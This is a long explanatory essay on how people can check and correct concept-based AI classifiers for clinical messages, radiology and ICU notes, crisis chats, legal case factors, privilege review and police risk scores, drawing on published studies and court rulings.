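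The average time per case can hide cases that a reviewer didn't read. A nurse who closes nine messages in two seconds each and leaves the tenth open during a four-minute phone call averages 26 seconds, which looks like careful reading. The share of messages she closes faster than anyone could read them is more informative, and so is whether she spends longer on longer messages. If a 300-word message takes her no longer than a 30-word one, she is probably reading neither.

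Planting errors in archived messages gives the most direct evidence of how often staff catch errors, because the clinic knows the right answers. The software should identify each message as a test as soon as the nurse has dealt with it, so that she doesn't phone a patient about a message from last year. The errors should include omissions, such as a missed report of chest pain, and should be rare enough that staff don't start looking for them. If a nurse finds 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent, so the clinic should combine results over several months or across the team before drawing conclusions.

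The clinic should decide in advance what it will do if the figures are bad. If nurses find fewer than 70 percent of the planted errors, it might halve the number of messages each nurse reviews and test again a month later. If they still miss as many with twice the time per message, workload is not the main problem, and the clinic should look at the concept definitions and the screen, or stop counting the nurse's review as a safeguard.

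## Medical text: urgent messages, clinical notes and radiology reports

A nurse can catch more errors if the software helps her find them. In surveys and interviews, clinicians say they want to know both why the software gave an output and when not to rely on it.

### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians about hypothetical tools, such as one that gives a high-risk score to a patient who looks well. The clinicians wanted to see which facts had driven the score so they could compare it with their own judgment. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and where it might fall short, for example because it had not used part of the patient's history. They had little use for explanations that showed similar past patients, because they would not have time to study those cases.

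Clinicians still want to know why an AI system produced its output. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, most of them in intensive or emergency care. All rated transparency as important or very important, and 79 percent agreed that understanding an AI system's output increases their trust. But 91 percent also said it was important that the software not disrupt their work. Three quarters would trust AI for a stable patient, compared with 44 percent for a critically ill one. These are the opinions of volunteers, and the accompanying interviews used mock alerts, so the study does not show how well clinicians would use an explanation.

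Clinicians' need for explanations also varies. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians treating HIV wanted to see why the software had flagged a patient before deciding whether to act, though not all of them needed explanations. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care, who valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar cases and less as they got used to a tool. When two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, the doctors and nurses didn't mind much as long as the alert was right. Every alert they saw was right, so the interviews cannot show whether conflicting reasons would help anyone notice a wrong one.

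Clinicians also want to know when not to rely on the output, which is harder to provide. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complained in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026). Explanations do not solve this problem. They can help less experienced staff but may lead to over-reliance if the tool's limits are unclear, according to research described in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025).

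A concept-based classifier meets the first wish directly and the second only in part. It can mark "reports chest pain" as uncertain or not stated, but it gives no warning if the detector is confident but wrong, or if the patient's main symptom is not on the list. Some of the clinicians in Toronto suggested that software should report a result only when it is very certain. That would be risky in a message queue, because a nurse could take the absence of a flag to mean the message is routine. A visible "unsure, please read" label would be safer.

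### Asking questions of a radiology report

The system described in *IP-CRR* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies chest radiology reports through a series of questions. It uses the radiologist's written text, not the X-ray.

1. The researchers extracted about 590,000 short facts from more than 220,000 reports, grouped similar ones and kept 520. One example is "increased bibasilar opacities", meaning more white areas at the base of both lungs.
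2. A language model, Flan-T5, reads a new report and answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" for each fact.
3. A neural network chooses which question to ask next, and a second network uses the answers so far to estimate how likely the disease is.
4. The questions stop when the estimate reaches 85 percent confidence, or after 200 questions.

The first network learns to approximate the rule

$$q_{k+1} = \arg\max_{q}\; I\big(q(X);\,Y \mid \text{answers to } q_1,\dots,q_k\big),$$

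where $X$ is the report, $Y$ is the diagnosis and $I$ is mutual information. In other words, the next question is the one whose answer should reduce the remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis most.

The table gives the average precision on about 40,000 test reports. Average precision is the share of flagged reports that have the finding, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. The last column gives the scores of CXR-BERT, an opaque medical language model that the researchers retrained in full for the task.

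| Finding | IP-CRR | Ordinary concept-based classifier | CXR-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.972 | 0.947 | 0.984 |
| Support devices | 0.959 | 0.934 | 0.970 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.962 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.892 | 0.791 | 0.964 |
| Calcified aorta | 0.578 | 0.345 | 0.992 |
| Pneumonia | 0.468 | 0.432 | 0.641 |

IP-CRR beat the ordinary concept-based classifier on every finding, but the opaque model, CXR-BERT, beat both. IP-CRR trailed CXR-BERT slightly on three findings and by a very wide margin on calcified aorta. Since CXR-BERT identified that finding almost perfectly from the same text, the information must be in the reports. IP-CRR probably lost it either because Flan-T5 gave wrong answers, which a radiologist could correct, or because the 520 facts did not cover it, which a radiologist could not fix by correcting answers.

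The "unknown" answer helps oversight because it gives missing information a separate value, which the usual design does not. Corrections would be less straightforward. Changing an early answer can change every question that follows, and the final estimate comes from a five-layer network, so nobody could work out the effect by hand. The questions also overlap. In one example about an enlarged heart, separate questions covered whether the heart was of top-normal size, moderately enlarged, slightly enlarged and normal in shape, so a doctor who disagreed would have to change several answers. Ge and colleagues did not test corrections or ask anyone to use the system.

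The number of questions is also a problem. For lung opacity, the system needed about 30 questions to reach an average precision of nearly 0.95. Reading them with their answers would take about a minute, while reading the report of about 45 words in the enlarged-heart example takes 11 seconds.

### Turning notes into answers

*ClinStructor* uses the notes made at admission to predict whether a patient will die in intensive care. A large language model reads 1,000 notes, proposes 20 questions for each, and scores how important each question seems. A program merges the duplicates and keeps the 50 questions with the highest total scores, such as "what is the patient's age?" The language model then answers all 50 for every patient, writing "N/A" where the answer isn't in the note. A smaller language model learns to predict death using only these answers.

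The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than one who survived. The best version scored 0.869, compared with 0.882 for a model trained on the full notes. With another family of models, the figures were 0.860 and 0.889. These losses in accuracy are modest, given that users can know which information the prediction used. A hospital can also delete a question it considers improper, such as one about occupation.

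It is less certain whether a doctor could correct the prediction by editing the answers. The final model receives only the answers, so it cannot recover the old result from the note, as a language model can when someone edits its stated reasons. But the answers are free text, and the answer to a broad question such as "what is the patient's medical history?" can include almost anything from the note. The researchers acknowledge that their system shows which features it used but not how each affected the outcome. They suggest, but have not built, a readout that adds up a separate contribution from each question, which would make the effect of an edit visible.

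A shorter list of questions may be enough. Between 40 and 50 percent of the answers were "N/A", and one model scored 0.849 with ten questions and 0.854 with all 50. Another scored only 0.741 with ten questions but reached 0.849 with twenty. A doctor who had just admitted the patient could check ten or twenty answers fairly quickly, since she would already know many of them.

### A failed attempt to steer a language model

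In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's concepts could fix missed emergencies. They used 400 short cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a severe allergic reaction, a dangerous drug combination or a risk of suicide. A physician wrote half the cases, including 132 of those with hazards. The rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

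The model was Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with a layer of 33,732 named concepts. It wrote a recommendation for each case, and a program counted a hazard as caught if the text contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day". The model caught 51 of the 144 hazards, or 35 percent. It also raised a false alarm on 78 of the 256 harmless cases, or 30 percent, so an alarm was only weak evidence of a hazard. With a broader list of phrases, the program counted 62 hazards caught and 85 false alarms.

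The researchers then tried to steer the model. For each case, they selected the 20 concepts whose values differed most between caught and missed hazards of the same category, leaving out the case itself. Where a category had too few cases, they used 20 concepts associated with hazards in general. They set all 20 to the same value, trying five values from 0 to 1. They also tried high values that had occurred naturally in caught cases. The table shows results for the physician-written cases.

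| Change | Missed hazards fixed, of 85 | Correct detections broken, of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high natural value | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

Setting the hazard concepts to 0 worked best of the five fixed values. It repaired 17 detections but broke more than that, and it did no better than changing concepts at random. Without the random comparison, the 17 repairs might have looked like evidence that steering works.

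One reason for the failure is that the concept layer was nearly empty. More than 99.9 percent of its values were below 0.01, and the selected concepts had almost the same average value in caught cases (0.053) as in missed ones (0.051). Basu and colleagues conclude that the layer contributed very little to the output, which means most of the information went through a side channel, which a concept-based classifier has to avoid.

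Chance may explain much of the rest. The model's original answers involved random sampling, and the researchers mention turning this off only for two methods tested on a different model. If any edit simply made the model answer again, and it raised an alarm a third of the time regardless of the case, edits would fix about 33 percent of the missed hazards and break about 67 percent of the correct detections. The random edits came close to these figures, fixing 31 percent and breaking 62 percent.

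A clinician would correct one concept because she had read the message and seen that the detector got it wrong. The researchers' steering program chose 20 concepts by their statistical association with a category of hazard, without checking whether any of them was wrong in the message concerned. Its best fixed setting turned them all off, while a nurse correcting a missed symptom would turn one on. The program also held the new values in place for every word of the message and the reply, whereas a correction to a classifier changes one number for the whole document.

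The models also differ. In the clinic's classifier, editing a concept always changes the score by a predictable amount, but Steerling-8B writes its answer with a large network that can use information other than the edited concept. As with the weak detectors in the breast-ultrasound study, Steerling-8B's starting predictions were also so poor that the result may be little evidence of how corrections would affect a good model.

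The study shows that having thousands of named, editable concepts does not guarantee that edits will help, so a buyer should ask for test results that include a random comparison. It does not show that a nurse's corrections would fail in a classifier without a side channel, and no clinician made corrections in the experiment.

Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the errors of Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model that caught 65 of the 144 hazards. Amplifying internal features associated with hazards changed none of its answers. Two other methods shifted the model's internal values towards those found in caught cases. At their strongest settings, one method fixed 16 of the 79 missed hazards but lost five of the 65 correct detections, and the other fixed 19 and lost four. However, the researchers appear to have calculated the shift from the same cases they tested it on, so the benefit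 could be smaller for new messages.

A simple classifier trained on Qwen's internal values separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. It may have relied partly on writing style, because most of the physician's cases were hazards and few of the real messages were. Telling the two sources apart would alone give an AUC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues suggest using such a classifier as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. This seems more promising for a clinic than steering, although the monitor would give that person no concepts to correct.

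### Crisis messages at a telehealth company

Software already gets some urgent messages to people faster, without anyone editing concepts. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health crisis chat messages* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system used at Cerebral, an American online mental health care company. The system looks for messages about suicide, violence towards others, domestic violence or self-harm.

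The system first discards messages that contain none of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages. A logistic regression then scores the rest by the words and short phrases they contain. Every ten minutes, a script posts likely crisis messages to a chat channel, where crisis specialists see each message and a link to the patient's medical record. The specialists review every flagged message and mark whether the flag was appropriate.

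Before the system came into use, patients waited more than nine hours on average for a response to a chat message. In October 2022, the median time from a patient's message to a specialist's review was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. Most of that time passed before the software posted the message, and specialists typically reviewed it within a minute of posting.

The improvement is probably real, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The first is an average, which a few very long waits could inflate, and comes from an internal analysis of chat messages. The second is a median for messages that the system flagged. There was also no control group. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a cleaner comparison from Crisis Text Line, a support service, where a machine learning model reduced the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three.

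The Cerebral system processed 102,471 patient messages that month. It reportedly caught 97.5 percent of crises (its sensitivity), and 66 percent of its flags were correct. It flagged roughly 25 of about 3,300 messages a day. The false alarms took time to review, but they may also have given the specialists a reason to keep reading instead of slipping into automation bias.

The number of missed crises is less certain. Swaminathan and colleagues analysed 17, four of which the word filter had discarded because they used phrases not on its list, such as "tired of being alive". But one of their tables gives 28 crises among the discarded messages. If that figure is right, the system caught about 93 percent. The true number of missed crises could be higher than either figure, because the researchers counted a crisis as missed only if staff later found it and reported it to the specialists.

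The company deliberately accepted many false alarms. Six clinicians, managers and data scientists said how many they would review to avoid missing one crisis, and the team settled on 20. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, a message is then worth reviewing when its probability $p$ of being a crisis satisfies

$$20\,p > 1-p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 0.048.$$

The team used a threshold of 0.01, which minimised this cost in its own data. A clinic could choose the threshold for its urgent queue in the same way, if it has enough staff to review the extra messages.

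The regression was readable, and the developers checked that the phrases it relied on made clinical sense. The specialists read the messages themselves and corrected the labels directly, so they did not need to see the weights. Messages that passed the word filter were typically about 30 words long.

### When a correction can arrive in time

For short urgent messages, a correction can arrive in time only if somebody opens the message. Reading it is then quicker than checking a list of concepts, so the concepts add little. They could be more useful for messages that the software did not flag. The software could look for messages that it would have classified as emergencies if it had detected one more symptom, and ask a nurse about that symptom, as in the ten-second example. Nobody has yet shown that this finds more emergencies than having the nurse read the same number of messages chosen by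 their score.

A single radiology report is also usually quicker to read than a list of findings. Concepts are more useful when a hospital sorts thousands of reports to find patients who need a follow-up appointment in the coming weeks, because a reviewer then has time to check the uncertain answers.

Admission notes and long discharge letters are the most promising candidates, because they take minutes to read and planning a patient's care over the next few days leaves time for a few checks. A doctor at the bedside of a deteriorating patient would do better to skip the list. Before relying on such corrections, a hospital would need a readout that responds predictably to edits, which *ClinStructor* lacks, and a test with doctors working at their normal pace.

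## Legal text: case outcomes, document review and risk decisions

Researchers described lawsuits with lists of readable concepts, called legal factors, decades before the concept bottleneck model got its name. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that strengthens one side's case. The best-known list covers American trade-secret cases, in which a company claims that somebody wrongly took or used its secret information. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) gives all 26 factors on that list. Factors such as "security measures" and "agreed not to disclose" help the company that sues, while others, such as "information could be reverse-engineered", help the defendant.

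Falakmasir and Ashley (2017), in *Utilizing Vector Space Models for Identifying Legal Factors from Text*, illustrate legal factors with a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Mason, the plaintiff, testified that he told only his bartenders the recipe, and that they mixed the drink in the back so that customers wouldn't learn it. This testimony supports the factor "security measures". A witness said that he could copy the recipe after tasting the drink, which supports "information could be reverse-engineered".

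A factor is either present in a case or absent, so a lawyer can correct it like any other concept. But legal experts decide in advance which side each factor favours, whereas in the clinic's classifier the negative weight for refill requests came from the training data. A system that follows the experts' list therefore cannot count security measures against the company that took them, whatever the training data contains.

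### Predicting outcomes from factors

Kevin Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus built an early system with the same two parts as a concept-based classifier. The detector, SMILE, looked for factors in written descriptions of the facts of a case. The readout, IBP, predicted who would win:

1. IBP splits the claim into issues, such as whether the information was valuable, whether the company kept it secret and whether the defendant used it.
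2. If all the factors that bear on an issue favour the same side, that side wins the issue.
3. If the factors conflict, IBP looks up earlier cases that share them. If those cases had different winners, it tries to explain the exceptions by especially strong factors, such as "no security measures".
4. IBP combines the issues into a prediction for the whole claim, or abstains.

IBP predicted outcomes well from factors that people had coded by hand. SMILE did much worse at its own task, finding those factors, and the two programs together had only some success. SMILE was therefore the part that most needed a lawyer's corrections. It worked better when the researchers replaced names with roles, such as "Trieman" with "defendant", because a name from one lawsuit does not help it recognise a factor in the next.

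Grabmair (2016) later built VJAP, which predicts outcomes by building a graph of arguments for each case, based on the values behind trade-secret law. With a readout like this or IBP, a correction changes which arguments and precedents apply, rather than moving a score by a fixed amount. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests how well language models compare cases that people have coded as factors, gives the example of a company that had no security measures and had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement. In the precedent, another company lost because it had no security measures. If a lawyer removes that factor from the current case, the two cases have no factor in common and can no longer be compared. She can follow this reasoning more easily than a change of 1.8 points, but she can't predict the effect of her correction without knowing the precedents.

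Detectors of legal factors in real court opinions remained weak for years. Falakmasir and Ashley used 172 opinions that legal experts had tagged with factors, and held back 30 percent for testing. Their best detectors reached a macro-F1 of 0.59. Averaged over the factors, one of these detectors was right about 80 percent of the time when it reported a factor, but it found only about half of the factors present. It recognised "security measures" in about 90 percent of the test opinions that had it, but missed "no security measures" in all ten that had that factor. IBP treats "no security measures" as strong enough to override other factors, so missing it could easily reverse a prediction.

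The detector's vocabulary suggests one reason for the errors. Its five most important words for "security measures" included "hinged" and "snap", which have nothing to do with secrecy and presumably came from the products in particular lawsuits. The labels also caused problems. The experts had tagged whole opinions, although a court usually discusses a factor in a sentence or two, and an opinion may mention a factor only when describing another case.

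Because most errors were omissions, a lawyer who checked only the reported factors would have found few of the errors. Finding the rest would have required reading the opinions themselves, which average about 147 sentences in the expert-tagged collection. At 20 words a sentence, reading one opinion takes about 12 minutes. That is practical for a lawyer preparing one case, but not for a firm that wants to sort 1,600 opinions.

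### What language models have added

Language models seem to have made factors easier to detect. Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three small open models and tested the classifiers on passages that expressed known factors. For every factor in every model, the best classifier almost perfectly separated passages with the factor from those without it (AUC of at least 0.998). Even classifiers that used a single internal feature reached AUCs between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the factor and the model.

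However, the test was much easier than reading court opinions. A language model wrote the passages, which were two to four sentences long and built around one factor each. A classifier that counted words and pairs of words also achieved a near-perfect AUC, whereas similar methods had stayed below 0.6 on macro-F1 with real opinions. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and the older detectors had far fewer training examples, but the gap suggests that the new passages contain wording that makes the factor obvious. The labels look sound, since people who checked 220 passages without seeing the labels agreed on 217.

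No published experiment appears to have tested whether correcting concepts improves predictions on legal text. The closest evidence comes from the doctoral students who corrected concepts in news articles and restaurant reviews. Zhang and Ashley studied whether a classifier can identify the factors, but not what would happen if a lawyer changed one. The attempt to steer a clinical language model failed, which suggests that editing a model's features may not help even when people can interpret them.

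### When the concept is what the parties dispute

A nurse who corrects "reports chest pain" can usually point to the words that prove her right. Legal concepts are harder to correct because whether one applies is often the question the court has to decide. Both sides may accept what Mason told his bartenders and still disagree about whether he took reasonable measures to protect the recipe. Until the court rules, a reviewer has no settled answer to use as the correction, and an appeal court may later disagree with the ruling.

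Some trade-secret opinions describe both the precautions a company took and the many it neglected, so the opposite factors "security measures" and "no security measures" both seem to apply. For IBP, the researchers kept whichever factor the court appeared to emphasise, but for SMILE they kept both. Either choice is defensible, so a reviewer who "corrects" one of these entries is choosing one defensible reading over another.

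Software can handle such a dispute by keeping both values and computing the label for each. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a plaintiff like Mason will win. It has a constant of −1.0 and four weights: 1.5 for reasonable security measures, 1.0 for a defendant who knew that the information was confidential, 0.8 for a unique product and −1.2 for information that others could reverse-engineer. Nobody disputes that the defendant knew about the confidentiality and that the product was unique. The table shows the predictions for the other two concepts.

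| Reasonable security measures | Could be reverse-engineered | Score | Probability that the plaintiff wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Yes | No | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| No | Yes | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| No | No | 0.8 | 0.69 |

The classifier predicts a loss only if the defendant wins both arguments. This is more useful to the plaintiff's lawyer than a single probability, because she learns that winning either argument would be enough, if the weights are right. It also removes the temptation to enter the value she hopes for and treat the result as a forecast.

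Designers could replace disputed concepts with plain facts, such as "told employees to keep the information secret" and "restricted access to the files". People would probably agree on these more often than they did on the vague email concepts. But whether the precautions were sufficient is still a matter of judgment, and the readout's weights would now determine the answer. A lawyer who disagreed would have to challenge a number derived from past cases. That may be acceptable for a prediction, but for a decision about somebody's rights, it seems better to show the judgment as a separate concept that a person has to settle.

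Disputed concepts also make it harder to test corrections. A correction curve needs true values, but values taken from courts' findings in decided cases would contain information about the outcome that nobody had when the lawsuit began. Judges write their opinions after deciding who wins, and a judge who rules for the company has good reason to describe its precautions favourably. A fair test would use documents from the start of a case, such as the complaint and the defendant's answer, and values that lawyers assigned without knowing the result.

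A correction to a disputed concept is a legal argument, so the software should store it as one. It should keep the detector's value alongside the new one and record who entered the correction, the date, the passage they relied on and their reason. It should also show whether the other side accepts the point, disputes it or has lost on it in court. Otherwise, a paralegal's guess can look like an established fact by the time of trial.

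### Rules for lawyers, courts and evidence

The leading American case on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had seen his score from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool whose maker kept the weights secret. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. The court disagreed, partly because Loomis could check whether the answers and criminal record behind the score were accurate. But it held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. It also required reports that contain a score to warn judges about its limitations.

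Loomis could thus correct the inputs but could not tell which corrections would matter. He could have seen this from a readable weighted sum. The court did not require one, but its ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and defence lawyers elsewhere could fairly ask for one. The duty to give independent reasons is also a good model for anyone who makes decisions with a concept-based classifier, because a judge can't fulfil it by approving a list of concepts.

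Courts must also decide whether a party may present the output of such software as evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. After a public consultation that drew more than 70 written comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, decided on 7 May not to recommend the proposal for now, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that critics feared the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data, and that the need for costly experts would favour richer parties.

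The Committee's revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft note adds that if nobody can explain the process, the court should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. An expert could still show reliability by describing how the system was trained and presenting studies that found a low error rate. The draft allows for both sides of the dispute between Rudin and Ghassemi's group, with explanation as the default.

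An expert witness could explain a concept-based classifier's readout directly but would need error rates for its concept detector. Courts would also look at what records the system keeps and whether someone can reproduce its output. If a party's employee had corrected any of the concepts, the opponent would want to know, so the party should be able to reproduce the result with and without the corrections.

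Rule 707 may never take effect. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a review by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that speakers at the Committee's expert panels on 15 October 2026 had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). For now, courts apply the existing rules.

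Most duties on lawyers likewise come from rules that predate AI. In July 2024, the American Bar Association applied its model rules of conduct to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which is influential but not binding. Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand what the tool can and cannot do, protect client confidences, supervise their staff and check the output as much as the tool and the task require. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts does not have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. A firm could justify using a concept detector in the same way, provided it tests every concept it relies on.

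The opinion also calls for the client's informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential information into a tool that learns from its users. A firm may therefore need a client's permission to retrain its detector on that client's corrected emails and then use it for another client. A clinic that learns from its own nurses' corrections also has privacy duties, but its patients are not normally in legal disputes with each other.

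Court policies on AI vary. Mondaq reports that the Alexandria division of the federal court for eastern Virginia plans no special orders on AI but will punish lawyers who cite non-existent cases. According to Baker Botts, the federal committee on civil procedure was due to consider in October whether lawyers should have to certify their use of AI, and its agenda materials included a recommendation against this. On 24 November, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee to develop safeguards and recommend training and oversight for AI in its courts. A developer therefore has to check each court's rules, as well as the duties that the EU attaches to software for judges.

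### Privilege review before a production deadline

Before an American trial, each side has to give the other the relevant documents it requests. It may hold back privileged ones, such as confidential messages asking a lawyer for legal advice. Under the federal rules, a party normally has 30 days to respond to a request, although the parties or the court often set later dates for handing over the documents. If a firm has 60,000 documents and ten reviewers who each work seven hours a day for ten days, they can spend an average of 42 seconds on each document.

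The most serious error is handing over a privileged document. Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an accidental disclosure does not waive privilege if the party took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. A court can also order that a disclosure in the case does not waive privilege. The opponent may have to return the document, but its lawyers will still know what they read. Withholding too much is also an error, because the other side can challenge each claim of privilege and the firm must be able to justify it.

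Some concepts in this task are easy to check. The address line usually shows whether a message went to an outsider, and the company can look up whether the sender was a lawyer. It is harder to tell whether the message asks for legal or business advice, and lawyers often disagree about it. A reviewer with 42 seconds can settle the first two concepts and should pass doubtful cases of the third to a senior colleague.

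A single correction can fix far more errors in legal document review than in a clinic's inbox. If the detector's records don't list M. Ortiz as the company's lawyer, correcting that entry once could fix the labels on 400 messages. Automatically applying this correction to other messages is safer than doing the same with a correction about "heavy pressure", because Ortiz's job doesn't depend on how a message is worded. The software still needs the dates Ortiz held the job, since Ortiz may have worked in sales until the previous summer.

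The firm should spend most of its checking time on documents the classifier has marked for release, especially those it would have marked privileged if one concept had been scored differently. It should also read a random sample. If 1,500 sampled documents contain no privileged ones, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2 percent, or 100 documents in a release of 50,000. The rate at which reviewers overrule the classifier will differ between cases, so the firm has to measure it.

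### Police risk scores

Police have even less time when a woman reports a violent partner and needs to know whether she can safely go home. Spain's police use VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* explains that an officer fills in a questionnaire and the software adds up the answers with fixed weights. VioGén is therefore not a text classifier. The officer in effect does the work of the concept detector, and the software supplies only the readout that turns the answers into a risk estimate.

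The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid in Madrid in 2022. Her husband had beaten her, and the police had to judge the danger before she left the station that night. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attacker had used a weapon. The VioGén algorithm rated the risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband later killed her. The rating determines what protection a woman gets, from occasional checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

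Officers can raise the VioGén score if they think the danger is greater, but they kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas Foundation gives the same figure and concludes that the system effectively decides on the protection. The figure is twelve years old and may not describe current practice. It also doesn't show how many of the accepted scores were wrong. If the software allows it, an officer who distrusts a score might change an answer instead of overriding the score, and a count of overrides would miss that.

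The psychologist in charge of VioGén declined to tell AlgorithmWatch the exact formula. Officers therefore see every concept but cannot work out which answer kept a score low, so they don't know which one to ask about again. A British tool under development for the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces would show the supervising officer how the software generated the score as well as the risk grade, according to *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police DARAT*. The supervisor would see both while finalising the grade, although it might be better to record an independent judgment first.

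*Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) reports that police in the Basque Country introduced a similar questionnaire to make up for a lack of human experts. The results also go to judges, who have to reconcile them with their own view of the danger. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, the form has 20 questions, and officers must ask at least 12. Up to eight answers may therefore be missing, and a judge needs to know which ones.

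A language model could one day fill in such a form from the written police report, which would make the system a concept-based text classifier. An officer who spent ten seconds checking each of the 35 answers would need about six minutes. That is practical during an interview at a police station, where the woman who knows most of the answers would be present, though it would be far too long for a message in a busy inbox. She may be too frightened to answer some questions, so the officer would still need a way to raise the risk level without changing any answer.
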